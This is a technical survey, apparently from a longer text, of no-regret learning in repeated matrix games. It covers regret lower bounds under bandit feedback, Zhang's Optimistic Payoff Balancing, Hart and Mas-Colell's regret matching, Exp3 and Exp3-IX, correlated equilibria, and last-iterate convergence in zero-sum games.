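|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows only that one of the two rows is bad. Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and the opponent plays Right in one round out of a thousand. The bad row then averages −0.001 and the good row 0. Even if the learner plays each row half a million times, each average has a standard error of 0.0014, so he cannot reliably tell the rows apart from his payoffs. If he plays the bad row half the time, he loses about 500. A learner who sees the opponent's columns can look at just the rounds where the opponent played Right. In those rounds the bad row always loses, and ten losses in a row are enough to identify it.

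Ito and colleagues use this construction, with Right played at a rate of 1/√T, to prove that learners who don't see the opponent's actions must sometimes lose on the order of √T. The opponent can inflict this loss because playing Right doesn't reduce his own payoff. In a game with a *strict* pure equilibrium, where any switch makes the player who switches worse off, he loses something in each round he does this. Ito and colleagues prove that Tsallis-INF then achieves logarithmic regret without seeing his actions. The constant can be as large as the inverse of the product of the learner's smallest loss from switching and the opponent's. This is unavoidable in general, because for each rule that works without seeing the opponent's actions, they construct a two-by-two game with a strict pure equilibrium and an opponent who makes the learner lose on the order of that inverse if the game lasts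 long enough.

### Why mixed equilibria are harder

When the learner has to randomise, knowing which rows to use is not enough. He must also get the probabilities right, and an opponent who knows the matrix can exploit any error. Maiti and colleagues study this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1/3 |

The learner's equilibrium strategy is to play Up with probability 1/3, which guarantees the value of 2/9. Suppose he follows the optimistic rule for a million rounds, and the opponent plays his equilibrium strategy for the first half. The learner has then visited (Down, Right) four times as often as (Up, Left), so the bonus is 0.016 for (Down, Right) and 0.033 for (Up, Left). These bonuses lower his probability of playing Up to about 0.326, even if the payoffs have no noise. The opponent then switches to Left, and the learner earns about 0.005 less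 than the value per round. His bonuses change so slowly that correcting the error takes a number of rounds proportional to the game's length T, and his total loss grows like √(T ln T).

Estimate-then-solve also fails when the learner repeats it every round, playing the equilibrium of the average payoffs so far. Maiti and colleagues prove this even for a learner who sees a noisy draw of the entire matrix after each round. Suppose Up pays about 0.5 against Left and 0.3 against Right, and Down pays about 0.3 against Left and 0.5 against Right. In one version of the game, both payoffs against Left are lower by a tiny amount η and both payoffs against Right are higher by η. In the other version, the payoffs against Left are higher by η and those against Right are lower by η. The value is 0.4 in both, but the learner should play Up slightly more than half the time in the first version and slightly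 less than half in the second.

If η is on the order of 1/√T, T observations aren't enough to tell which version he is in. Whenever he plays Up at most half the time, he loses at least η against Left in the first version, and whenever he plays it at least half the time, he loses at least η against Right in the second. So in one of the two versions he loses at least η in a large share of rounds, which adds up to a loss on the order of √T. These matrices depend on T, whereas the optimistic rule fails on one fixed matrix. But the gaps between their payoffs stay at about 0.2, so they are easy by the usual measures.

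### Moving with the opponent

The argument assumes that the learner ignores the opponent's actions. In the first version, if the learner plays Up too rarely, the opponent can exploit this only by playing Left, which the learner can see. The learner doesn't need to know which version he is in, because he can raise the probability of Up slightly whenever he sees Left and lower it slightly whenever he sees Right.

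A short calculation shows how much this helps. Return to the game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, and let z be the difference between the learner's probability of Up and the correct 1/3. His expected payoff is 2/9 + sz, where s is 2/3 against Left and −1/3 against Right. After each round he adds ηs to his probability of Up, where η is now a small step size. The square of z then changes by 2ηsz + η²s². Adding this up over N rounds and rearranging gives

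total shortfall = (z₁² − z²_{N+1})/(2η) + (η/2)·Σs²,

where z₁ is the error at the start and z_{N+1} the error at the end. With 10,000 rounds, a starting error of 0.01 and η = 1/10,000, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 0.22. The learner loses less than 1 in total, whatever the opponent does. If he had kept his strategy fixed at 0.01 below the correct probability, an opponent who always played Left would have taken 67.

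Maiti and colleagues build their method on such small steps. The learner first plays the equilibrium of the average matrix until he knows which rows and columns the equilibrium uses. Then he plays in runs of doubling length. In each run he holds his estimated matrix fixed, starts near its equilibrium, takes steps of order 1/N and stays within about 1/√N of that equilibrium, where N is roughly the number of observations behind the estimate. He multiplies his estimates of s, which are off by about 1/√N, by an error z of the same size, so the resulting mistakes add up to a constant over N rounds. With logarithmic factors included, the regret is of order ln T in each run, and there are about ln T runs, so the total regret is of order log² T.

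They prove this for games of any size if the learner sees a noisy draw of the whole matrix after every round. If he sees only the payoff of the cell he visits, they prove it for two-by-two games. In simulations of up to 100 million rounds on the game above, the regret of the optimistic rule and of Exp3 grew roughly like √T, while the new method's regret leveled off. For larger games, the theoretical constant can grow exponentially with the number of actions the equilibrium uses, but regret showed no such growth in simulations with up to 100 actions and full-matrix feedback.

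Larger games with ordinary feedback are difficult because the opponent decides how well the learner knows each column. The learner may have a million observations of one column, a thousand of another and none of a third, but must coordinate several adjustments that rely on all of them.

### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, solves this problem for every finite matrix. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The method, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, combines optimism about unknown cells with small steps around an estimated equilibrium. It works in separate runs, and the learner starts each one with no data. The planned run lengths are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. For a run of H rounds, let ℓ = ln(64nm(H + 1)⁴), which grows like the logarithm of H.

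The learner sets a cell's payoff to 1, the maximum, until he has observed it h times, where h is about 2ℓ². After that he uses the average of the observed payoffs. In a two-by-two game, h is 4,982 in the run of 65,536 rounds and 17,773 in the next run, which lasts 4.3 billion rounds. The optimistic entries reduce his total payoff by at most 2h per cell, or 2nmh over all nm cells. A column that the opponent withholds keeps its entries of 1 and doesn't affect the learner's strategy.

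**Choosing a reference strategy.** The learner next needs a starting strategy that can be adjusted in any direction, and choosing one is difficult when many strategies are optimal. Suppose Up gives the learner 0 against both columns, while Down gives 0 against Left and 1 against Right. Every mixture of Up and Down guarantees the game's value of 0, but only those with some weight on Down get more than 0 against Right.

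To find such a point, he takes all strategies that guarantee a payoff within 2ε of the value of the filled-in matrix, where ε = 1/√ℓ. Among them he chooses the one that maximises the sum of the logarithms of every row's probability and of the surplus over the guaranteed level against every column. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, this keeps the probabilities and surpluses away from zero where possible. Zhang then removes every row whose probability is at most a threshold τ and rescales the rest, since even a small probability on a bad row would reduce the learner's payoff in every round, as constant trials would. Columns with a surplus above τ need no further attention, and Zhang calls the remaining columns *binding*.

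**Comparing the binding columns.** The learner picks a binding column he already knows well as a baseline and subtracts its payoffs from those of each other binding column. Under an optimal strategy, all binding columns give him the same expected payoff, so each of these differences is zero on average. In the game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3, the only difference is Left minus Right, and its expected value is the learner's probability of playing Up minus 1/3.

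In larger games some differences follow from others, but noise can make them look independent. The learner goes through the columns from the best known to the least known. He accepts a new difference only if it is independent of those already accepted for every error his confidence bounds allow. Each accepted difference gives him one direction to adjust his strategy in.

**Taking small steps.** For each direction, the learner computes an error scale e = √(2ℓ/c), where c is the smallest number of observations in any cell of the corresponding column, counting only the rows he kept. He lets the payoff difference vary between −4e and 4e. A true optimal strategy lies within ±2e, so there is room on both sides of it. After each round he takes a small step in the directions that raise his payoff against the column he has just seen. The steps are of order e², so they shrink like 1/c, while the allowed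 range shrinks like 1/√c. In the run of 4.3 billion rounds, with ten million observations, he keeps his probability of Up within about 0.017 of the estimate.

His estimates of how a step changes his payoff against each column also contain errors, and the same error would push him the wrong way repeatedly. He therefore moves each estimate towards zero by the width of its confidence interval. If a step in some direction has no effect on his payoff against a column, seeing that column never makes him take that step.

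The learner holds all of this fixed until some cell's count reaches h, 2h, 4h or a later doubling. Then he recalculates everything and returns to the new estimated strategy. There are at most about nm log H such epochs.

### Why the opponent cannot win by withholding columns

Zhang's proof compares two totals within an epoch. V adds up the costs of estimation error, e² for each round in which the opponent's column affects a direction. U measures how lopsided the opponent's play has been, weighting the net push in each direction by its e. Zhang proves that

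regret in the epoch ≤ bℓ + bV − U and V ≤ aℓ + aεU,

where a and b depend only on the matrix. If the opponent keeps choosing a column that the learner knows poorly, he fills its cells with observations, and the epoch soon ends. If he instead keeps returning to well-known columns that affect the same direction, they all push the learner the same way, and the learner follows and earns a surplus. Since ε shrinks as runs get longer, abε eventually falls below 1. The surplus then pays for the estimation errors that come with it, and what remains is of order ℓ.

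An epoch therefore costs on the order of log H, and there are on the order of log H epochs. Filling in unknown cells costs on the order of log² H. Adding up the runs gives the theorem: for every finite payoff matrix A there is a constant C(A) such that

R(T) ≤ C(A)·(ln(eT))² for every T ≥ 1,

against every opponent, where e is here the base of natural logarithms. The learner needs to know neither the length of the game nor anything about its equilibria. This is one logarithm more than the regret that O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured to be impossible.

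The theorem bounds how much the learner loses, but his strategy may stay far from an equilibrium of the true game. For example, against an opponent who never plays rock, he settles near the mixture of rock and scissors that beats that opponent. When actions are observed and both players follow a suitable rule, their strategies can also come close to equilibrium, as in Zhang's *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026).

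### In what sense this is local exploration

The learner stays close to an estimated optimal strategy, the reference, in steps that resemble what Wu and colleagues call local exploration. In long enough runs, he gives every row in the reference a probability bounded away from zero, so he keeps sampling those rows in whatever columns the opponent plays. He gives no probability to rows outside the reference. He adjusts the probabilities of the rows in it in response to the opponent's play to earn more, and better estimates are a by-product.

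Filling an unknown cell with 1 can completely change the matrix's equilibrium and move the learner to a row he has hardly used, so exploration is not local. He plays that row only if the columns the opponent chooses make the cell relevant, and only until he has observed the cell h times.

### What the constant hides

Zhang gives no formula for C(A). The argument with V and U needs runs longer than some length that depends on the matrix, and C(A) has to cover everything the learner loses before then. The threshold τ shows how long that can take. It is the smaller of 1/(2n) and ℓ^(−1/4), so with two rows it stays at 0.25 until the planned run exceeds about 10²⁷ rounds. Consider this game:

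| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | −1 |
| **Down** | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The game's value is 0, and the learner should play Up with probability 0.2. After about 4.3 billion rounds, he begins a run planned to last 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rounds. Once he has observed the cells enough times, the sum of logarithms is largest when he plays Up with probability about 0.23. This is below the cutoff of 0.25, so he removes Up and plays only Down. If the opponent always plays Left, the learner then loses 0.25 in every remaining round of the run. With these parameters, he does not keep Up permanently until the run that begins after about 3 × 10³⁸ rounds.

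This does not contradict the theorem, since C(A) can be large enough to cover all those losses. Zhang chose the parameters to make the proof work and reports no experiments. Other thresholds might do much better in games of a realistic length, but the theorem does not apply to them.

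## No-regret play from a player's own payoffs

Zhang's learner has to see the opponent's column, but a player who sees only his own payoffs can still estimate whether another action would have earned him more. Several simple rules use these estimates to drive a player's regret to zero. When every player follows such a rule, the long-run frequencies of play approach a correlated equilibrium or a weaker form of it, and in zero-sum games each player's frequencies approach a Nash equilibrium.

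### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, start with players who know their own payoff matrices and see each other's actions. Suppose a player has just used action j. For every other action k, he works out how much more he would have earned per round if he had played k every time he played j:

D(j, k) = (1/t) Σ [u(k, b) − u(j, b)].

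Here t is the number of rounds so far, the sum runs over the rounds in which he played j, and b is the other players' actions in each of those rounds. He switches from j to k with probability D(j, k)/μ if D(j, k) is positive and with probability 0 otherwise. He stays at j with the remaining probability. The constant μ must be large enough that he always has some chance of staying. With m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, any μ above m − 1 is large enough.

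Suppose the players of the example game start at (T, L) with μ = 2.5. As long as the row player has played only T against L, D(T, B) is 0.5, so he switches to B with probability 0.2 each round, which takes five rounds on average. He never goes back, because T always earns less than B. Playing R instead of L would have earned the column player less in the rounds at (T, L) and more in the rounds at (B, L), so he can switch to R only after more rounds at (B, L) than at (T, L). Once he switches, both players stay at the equilibrium (B, R) permanently.

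Neither player tries actions at random here, because both can look up the payoff an untried action would have given. Hart and Mas-Colell stress that their rule needs no such trials, but it does need some chance that a player repeats his last action. Suppose two players want to choose the same one of two actions and have just chosen different ones. If each always switched when he had any regret, both would switch, mismatch again, and repeat this forever.

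### Estimating regret from realised payoffs

Under own-payoff feedback, a player who used j cannot look up what k would have paid in that round. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, which followed a year later, Hart and Mas-Colell therefore use the payoffs he received when he did play k. The estimated regret is

C(j, k) = (1/t) [Σ (p(j)/p(k))·u − Σ u].

The first sum runs over the rounds in which he played k, and the second over those in which he played j. In each round, u is the payoff he received, and p(j) and p(k) are the probabilities of his choosing j and k in that round. The ratio p(j)/p(k) is the importance weight 1/p(k) multiplied by p(j), the probability that he would play j in that round. Averaged over his own random draw, each round therefore adds the same amount to C as to D.

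After playing j, he plays each other action k in the next round with probability

(1 − δ)·min{C⁺(j, k)/μ, 1/(m − 1)} + δ/m,

where C⁺ is C if that is positive and 0 otherwise. He plays j with the remaining probability. The term δ/m is a *tremble*, a small probability that every action gets whatever the estimates are, so δ is the exploration rate λ under another name.

Take μ = 2.5 and δ = 0.1 for the row player, who starts at T while the column player keeps to L. Until he tries B, the first sum in C(T, B) is empty, so the estimate cannot be positive and he gives B a probability of 0.05. Suppose he first tries B in round 20, having earned 9 points from 19 rounds of T. B pays 1, which he multiplies by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and so

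C(T, B) = (19 − 9)/20 = 0.5,

which happens to be exactly the true regret. His last action is now B, so the next round depends on C(B, T). This is (9 × 0.05/0.95 − 1)/20, or about −0.03, and he stays at B unless he trembles. If a tremble takes him back to T in round 21 and he earns 1 there, C(T, B) is 9/21, about 0.43, and he returns to B with probability 0.9 × 0.43/2.5 + 0.05, or about 0.20.

The estimate can also be far off. If he had first tried B in round 5, after earning 2 points from four rounds of T, C(T, B) would have been (19 − 2)/5 = 3.4, although no real regret in this game can exceed 0.5. The limit of 1/(m − 1) in the rule keeps such estimates from producing probabilities that add up to more than 1.

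Without the tremble, the row player would never leave T, because he would try B only after C(T, B) became positive, which cannot happen until he has tried B. The tremble also keeps the weights from exceeding m/δ.

With a constant δ, the frequencies of play approach only an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as δ does. To remove the error, the players let the tremble fade like δ/t^γ, but the convergence proof requires γ to be below 1/4. A single payoff in round t can then have a weight of up to m·t^γ/δ, which can change C, an average over t rounds, by an amount of order t^(γ − 1). At γ = 1 these changes would not shrink, so C, like any importance-weighted average, would not settle. The proof needs a stricter limit because it divides play into blocks that are long enough for the player's switches to average out but short enough for his regrets to stay almost constant, and large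 jumps in C leave less room for such blocks. Since the limit of 1/4 comes from the method of proof, faster fading may also work, and it would reduce the players' payoffs less.

### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution ψ and privately tells each player his own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to obey whenever the others do. In symbols, for each player and every pair of his actions j and k,

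Σ ψ(j, b)·[u(k, b) − u(j, b)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' actions b. If ψ is the actual frequency of each combination of actions in the first t rounds, the left-hand side is exactly D(j, k). The frequencies of play therefore converge to the set of correlated equilibria exactly when all the players' positive regrets shrink to zero, and no mediator has to exist.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that this happens with probability one if every player uses regret matching. The same holds for the version that uses only a player's own payoffs, if the tremble fades slowly enough. In both cases the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, but they may keep drifting without settling on one distribution. In the example game, the row player would not obey an instruction to play T, and a column player who expects B would not obey an instruction to play L. (B, R) is therefore the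 only correlated equilibrium, and the frequencies converge to it under both rules.

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent of one another. Regret matching does not guarantee independence, because all the players react to the same history. A variant of rock-paper-scissors from Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows how much this can matter. It punishes both players for a tie:

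| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −6, −6 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | −6, −6 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −6, −6 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. They tie in a third of the rounds and average −2. Suppose instead that they start at (Rock, Paper) and take turns switching to the action that beats the other's last choice. The row player moves to scissors, the column player to rock, the row player to paper, and so on. They go through six cells without a tie, and each averages 0. In the rounds in which a player chose paper, his opponent chose rock and scissors equally often, so paper averaged 0, while rock would have averaged −2.5 and scissors −3.5. The same holds for the other two actions. Neither player has any regret at the end of a cycle, so these frequencies are a correlated equilibrium,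 although the players' choices are not independent, since they never choose the same action.

Learning rules can produce similar cycles. Fictitious play can cycle forever in Lloyd Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, although that game too has only one Nash equilibrium (*Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, 2013). *Algorithmic Aspects of Strategic Trading* (2025) simulated no-regret traders and found that the outcome depended on a market parameter. The traders settled on a pure Nash equilibrium for some values, but for others their choices were strongly correlated and they had still not reached one after 2,500 rounds.

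### Coarse correlated equilibrium

The regrets in D compare actions pair by pair. If the players remove only their external regret, the frequencies of play are guaranteed only to approach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the mediator's advice.

In Hartline's game, alternating between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors) is such an equilibrium. Each player averages 0, and would average 0 by always playing rock, −3.5 by always playing paper and −2.5 by always playing scissors. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that his opponent will play scissors, so he would do better playing rock.

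*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) points out that coarse correlated equilibria can even consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Suppose each player of Hartline's game gets two extra actions, which work like paper and scissors but always pay 0.1 more, so the originals are now dominated. If the players keep alternating between the two original cells, the new actions would earn a player only −3.4 and −2.4 if played every round, so neither player has any external regret.

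This cannot happen to a player with two actions. When he compares his record with always playing B, the rounds in which he played B cancel out, leaving only the rounds in which he played T, so external regret and D agree. Every rule without external regret therefore leads to (B, R) in the example game.

### Exp3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed the rule Exp3 for a gambler whose slot machines may pay out in any pattern at all. A player in a game can use it without knowing that he has opponents. After each round he makes an importance-weighted estimate of every action's payoff and adds it to that action's running total G(a). He then plays action a with probability

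p(a) = (1 − λ)·e^(λG(a)/m) / Σ e^(λG(b)/m) + λ/m,

where the sum runs over all his actions b. The exponential favours actions with high totals, and the last term is uniform exploration. With two actions and λ = 0.1, the row player begins at 1/2 each. If he plays B and receives 1, he records 2 for B, and its probability rises to about 0.52.

Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

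(e − 1)λT + (m ln m)/λ

after T rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1. A larger λ makes the player waste more rounds on trials and react more strongly to noise, while a smaller one makes him learn more slowly. The best compromise is a λ of about √(m ln m/(1.72T)), for which the regret is at most 2.63√(Tm ln m). With two actions and a million rounds, λ is about 0.0009 and the regret at most about 3,100, or 0.003 a round. Uniform exploration then accounts for only about 450 rounds of each action. No rule can do much better in the worst case, because for every rule there are slot machines that cause a regret of order √(mT).

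With such a small λ, a single estimate can be as large as m/λ, here more than 2,000. Hartline gives a simple proof that allows for estimates as large as m/λ in every round. It needs a λ of about 0.011 for the same problem and guarantees only an average regret of 0.033. The sharper proof accounts for how rarely large estimates occur. The variance of the estimate for action a can be as large as 1/p(a), but the player chooses a only with probability p(a), and the product of the two is at most 1. Noise in the estimate for an action therefore does little harm, however rarely the player uses that action.

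Exp3 controls only external regret, so when all players use it, their play is guaranteed to approach only the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to get the stronger result. As Hartline describes it, the player runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each of his m actions, and copy j learns what he should play instead of j. He then finds probabilities p such that choosing copy j with probability p(j) and following its advice plays each action i with probability p(i). Copy j receives the payoffs multiplied by p(j). If no copy's average regret exceeds r, replacing each action by its best substitute would have gained the player at most mr per round. The method also works with estimated payoffs.

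A second version of Hart and Mas-Colell's rule uses self-reproducing probabilities and removes a player's regrets whatever the others do. Plain regret matching does not guarantee this, because an opponent who knows the rule can keep the player's regrets positive.

### Exploration without uniform trials

The bound for Exp3 limits regret on average over many repetitions of the game. In a single run, the estimates can fluctuate so much that the regret is far larger. Auer and colleagues handled this with a variant that adds a bonus to each estimate and keeps the uniform trials. Theorists widely believed that a player needs on the order of √(mT) such trials for a guarantee that holds with high probability.

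Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, proves that he does not need them. His rule, Exp3-IX, works with losses, which for payoffs between 0 and 1 are simply 1 minus the payoff. If the player chose a with probability p(a) and lost ℓ, he records

ℓ/(p(a) + β)

for that action and 0 for the others, where β is a small constant. An action's probability falls exponentially with its recorded losses, and the rule has no uniform term.

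The player still comes back to neglected actions. An action he doesn't play records no loss, so its weight stays the same while the weights of the actions he plays fall. He could keep playing one action indefinitely only if it hardly ever lost, and then no other action could do much better. The constant β limits every loss estimate to at most 1/β. It also makes the estimates too low on average, especially for rarely played actions. For example, an action with p(a) = β appears to lose only half of what it really loses. These low estimates make the player more likely to try such actions again.

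With two actions and a million rounds, the best earlier regret bound that held with 95 percent probability was about 14,000, and Neu's is about 7,700. Every action still has a positive probability in every round, but the player no longer sets a minimum for it, so he can almost stop playing bad actions instead of losing payoff on them at a constant rate.

### Average play in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, low external regret is enough to bring the players' average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium. Let x̄ and ȳ be the frequencies with which the row and column players have used their actions, and g the row player's average payoff. The row player's average regret r₁ is the payoff of his best single action against ȳ, minus g. The column player loses g per round, so his average regret r₂ is g minus the lowest payoff to which a single column would have held x̄. Adding the two cancels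 g:

r₁ + r₂ = maxₐ u(a, ȳ) − min_b u(x̄, b).

If the players drew their actions independently from x̄ and ȳ, the row player's expected payoff would lie between the two terms on the right. Neither player could then gain more than r₁ + r₂ by switching, so (x̄, ȳ) is an ε-equilibrium with ε = r₁ + r₂. If each player has two actions and both use Neu's rule for a million rounds, ε is at most about 0.015 with at least 90 percent probability.

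*Sampling Equilibria* (2022) uses the larger of the two regrets in this bound instead of their sum, which makes the bound too strong. Suppose that in 16 rounds of Matching Pennies the column player shows heads 12 times, the row player shows heads 8 times, and the coins match 10 times. Each player's average regret is 0.25, but if both players used their overall frequencies, the row player could gain 0.5 by switching to always showing heads.

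The argument fails in other games because the two players' payoffs do not sum to zero. A couple in the Battle of the Sexes who alternate together between the two films have no regret, and each averages 1.5. But if the husband chose each film independently with probability 1/2, the wife would expect 1 from film 1 and only 0.5 from film 2, so she would not randomise.

### Play that cycles while its average converges

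The result for zero-sum games says nothing about the strategies the players use in any given round. Suppose both players of Matching Pennies use exponential weights and see the expected payoff of each action, with steps so small that time is effectively continuous. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players show heads. They change at the rates

x′ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and y′ = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

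The row player moves towards heads when the column player shows heads more than half the time, and the column player moves towards heads when the row player shows heads less than half the time. These equations keep the product x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) constant. The product is 1/16 at the equilibrium, its highest possible value. If the players start at x = 0.75 and y = 0.5, the product is 3/64, so they can never reach the equilibrium. They pass through (0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.75), return to the start and repeat the cycle. Over a full cycle each player shows heads half the time, and their average regret falls like 1/t.

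Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that this behaviour is typical of a large family of continuous-time no-regret rules, including this one. In zero-sum games that have an equilibrium using every action, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. In zero-sum games generally, play can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

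With steps of a fixed size, the players move away from the equilibrium instead of cycling around it. If they start at (0.75, 0.5) and take a step of 0.1, y falls to 0.475 and the product drops from 0.04688 to 0.04676, which puts them slightly outside the closed path. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that exponential weights diverge from the equilibrium whenever the equilibrium uses every action. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) have each player draw an action and update on what each of their own actions would have earned against the opponent's draw. The strategies then drift towards pure ones, whereas the equilibrium of Matching Pennies mixes both actions equally. Average regret can still vanish, as *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves for gradient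 descent with fixed steps in zero-sum games with two actions per player.

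## Period-by-period convergence in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, no-regret rules bring the players' average strategies close to an equilibrium, but their current strategies may circle around it or drift away. A player could switch to his average strategy, but until then an opponent who knows his current strategy can exploit him. Theorists who want the current strategies to converge measure them by their *duality gap*, the sum of what each player could gain by changing his strategy while the other's stays fixed. The sum r₁ + r₂ in the last section was the duality gap of the average strategies, which shrinks like 1/√t over t rounds with a good no-regret rule.

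### A pull towards the middle

Regularisation stops the cycling. Suppose each player of Matching Pennies adds τH(x) to his payoff, where H(x) = −Σ x(a) ln x(a) is the *entropy* of his strategy x. Entropy is largest when he plays all his actions equally often, and τ sets the strength of the bonus. Exponential weights then changes the row player's probability of heads at the rate

x′ = x(1 − x)[2(2y − 1) − τ ln(x/(1 − x))],

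and the column player's formula changes in the same way. Let a = x − 1/2 and b = y − 1/2 be the distances from the equilibrium. When they are small, the equations reduce to

a′ = b − τa and b′ = −a − τb.

The terms b and −a make the players circle, but their effects on the squared distance a² + b² cancel. The squared distance therefore falls at the rate 2τ(a² + b²), and the players spiral inwards. At τ = 0.1 the distance halves about every 7 units of time.

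Some games pull play toward equilibrium without any bonus. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) proved in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* that, in a class of continuous-action games that includes Cournot competition, a family of no-regret rules converges to the equilibrium with probability one even if players see only their own payoffs. Matrix games lack this pull because their payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so the bonus has to provide it.

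The bonus also moves the equilibrium. For the two firms that each charge a low or a high price, Low earns 0.25 more than High whatever the rival does. With an entropy bonus, a firm's best strategy is the *smoothed best response*, which gives each action the probability

σ(a) = e^(q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(q(b)/τ),

where q(a) is the action's expected payoff. At τ = 0.1 the firm charges High in 7.6 percent of rounds and loses 0.019 a round on average. When both players use smoothed best responses to each other, their duality gap is at most 2τ ln A, where A is the larger number of actions, so they can approach a true equilibrium by lowering τ. But at τ = 0.01 the firm would charge High about once in 72 billion rounds. Weakening the regularisation removes the trials along with the error.

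### A fast estimate and a slow strategy

A player who sees only his own payoffs doesn't know q and has to estimate it while his opponent is also learning. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, let the estimates change quickly and the strategy slowly. In the version that Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) analyse in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, each player does the following in every round:

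1. He draws an action a from his current strategy x and receives a payoff u.
2. He adds (α/x(a))·(u − q(a)) to his estimate q(a) and leaves his other estimates alone.
3. He moves his strategy a share β of the way towards the smoothed best response to his estimates, where β is much smaller than α.

In Matching Pennies with α = 0.1, β = 0.001 and τ = 0.5, suppose both players begin with equal probabilities and estimates of 0. If the row player shows heads and wins 1, his estimate for heads rises to 0.2. The smoothed best response now puts probability 0.60 on heads, and he moves his own probability of heads a thousandth of the way there, from 0.5 to 0.5001.

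Dividing by x(a) gives the estimates for rarely used actions larger steps, so all the estimates move at the same speed on average. They mostly reflect the last ten rounds or so, during which the opponent's probabilities change by at most about 0.01. The player therefore compares his actions against nearly the same opponent strategy, although he never sees what the opponent does.

Leslie and Collins proved that with a fixed τ and suitably shrinking steps, the strategies converge almost surely in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players receive the same payoff. The limit is a pair of mutual smoothed best responses, which Leslie and Collins call a *Nash distribution*. Convergence fails in Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors and in a version of Matching Pennies with more than two players.

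Leslie and Collins (2005) add in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that players who choose by estimated payoffs alone cannot generally play an exact Nash equilibrium. In the game with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal, the learner plays Up with probability 1/3 at equilibrium, and both rows have an expected payoff of 2/9. But a smoothed best response to equal estimates plays both rows equally often. To play Up with probability 1/3, the learner must estimate Down's payoff to be τ ln 2 higher than Up's, which requires his opponent to keep playing slightly away from equilibrium.

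### Exploration left over from the start

Faizal and colleagues give the first bound polynomial in 1/ε on the number of rounds this rule needs without added trials. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected duality gap is at most ε after a number of rounds of order A¹⁰/ε^(8+ν), up to a logarithmic factor. ν can be any positive number, but the constants grow as it shrinks. For two actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹¹ rounds, ignoring constants.

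Earlier bounds grew exponentially in 1/ε because a smoothed best response can make an action as rare as the high price at τ = 0.01. In the analysis by Faizal and colleagues, the players start by playing all actions equally often. Each round lowers any action's probability by at most a fraction β, so after K rounds every action still has a probability of at least (1 − β)^K/A. Faizal and colleagues choose β and K so that this lower bound stays roughly proportional to ε/A until the end of the run. The players thus try every action often enough because some of the initial uniform strategy remains, and the guarantee applies only to the end of the planned run.

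The exponent is 8 because of how small β has to be. A small τ makes the smoothed best response very sensitive to errors in the estimates, so the strategy must move more slowly than the estimates by a factor proportional to τ³, and hence to ε³. The square of this factor appears in β, which gives ε⁶. Estimates for rare actions are noisy, and because the floor on action probabilities is proportional to ε, β must be smaller by another factor of ε. Keeping the effect of the noise below ε requires one more factor of ε.

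### Rates for the current strategies

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) obtained the first rate of this kind for players who see only their own payoffs, in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. They add an entropy term to Neu's rule Exp3-IX and let its strength fade like t^(−1/8). With high probability, the duality gap is of order t^(−1/8) in every round, and a variant achieves t^(−1/6) in expectation. They also keep every probability above 1/(At²), but with two actions this guarantees less than one expected trial of each action over the whole game, so the entropy term must produce the trials. After a million rounds the term's strength is still 0.18, and at the regularised equilibrium each of the two firms would charge High in 20 percent of rounds.

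Another approach is to play the running average itself. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) have each player run a no-regret rule in the background and always play the average of the strategies it has produced. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, each player can recover the payoffs the background rule needs by subtraction. For example, if the column player's average probability of heads is 0.50 after nine background strategies and 0.55 after ten, the tenth must have been 10 × 0.55 − 9 × 0.50 = 1. Players who know the expected payoffs of all their actions can do this without slowing convergence, and they reach a gap of order 1/t. Players who see only their own payoffs must estimate both averages, and an error of 0.01 in each can become 0.19 after the subtraction. Because errors are magnified this way, the rate is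 only t^(−1/5).

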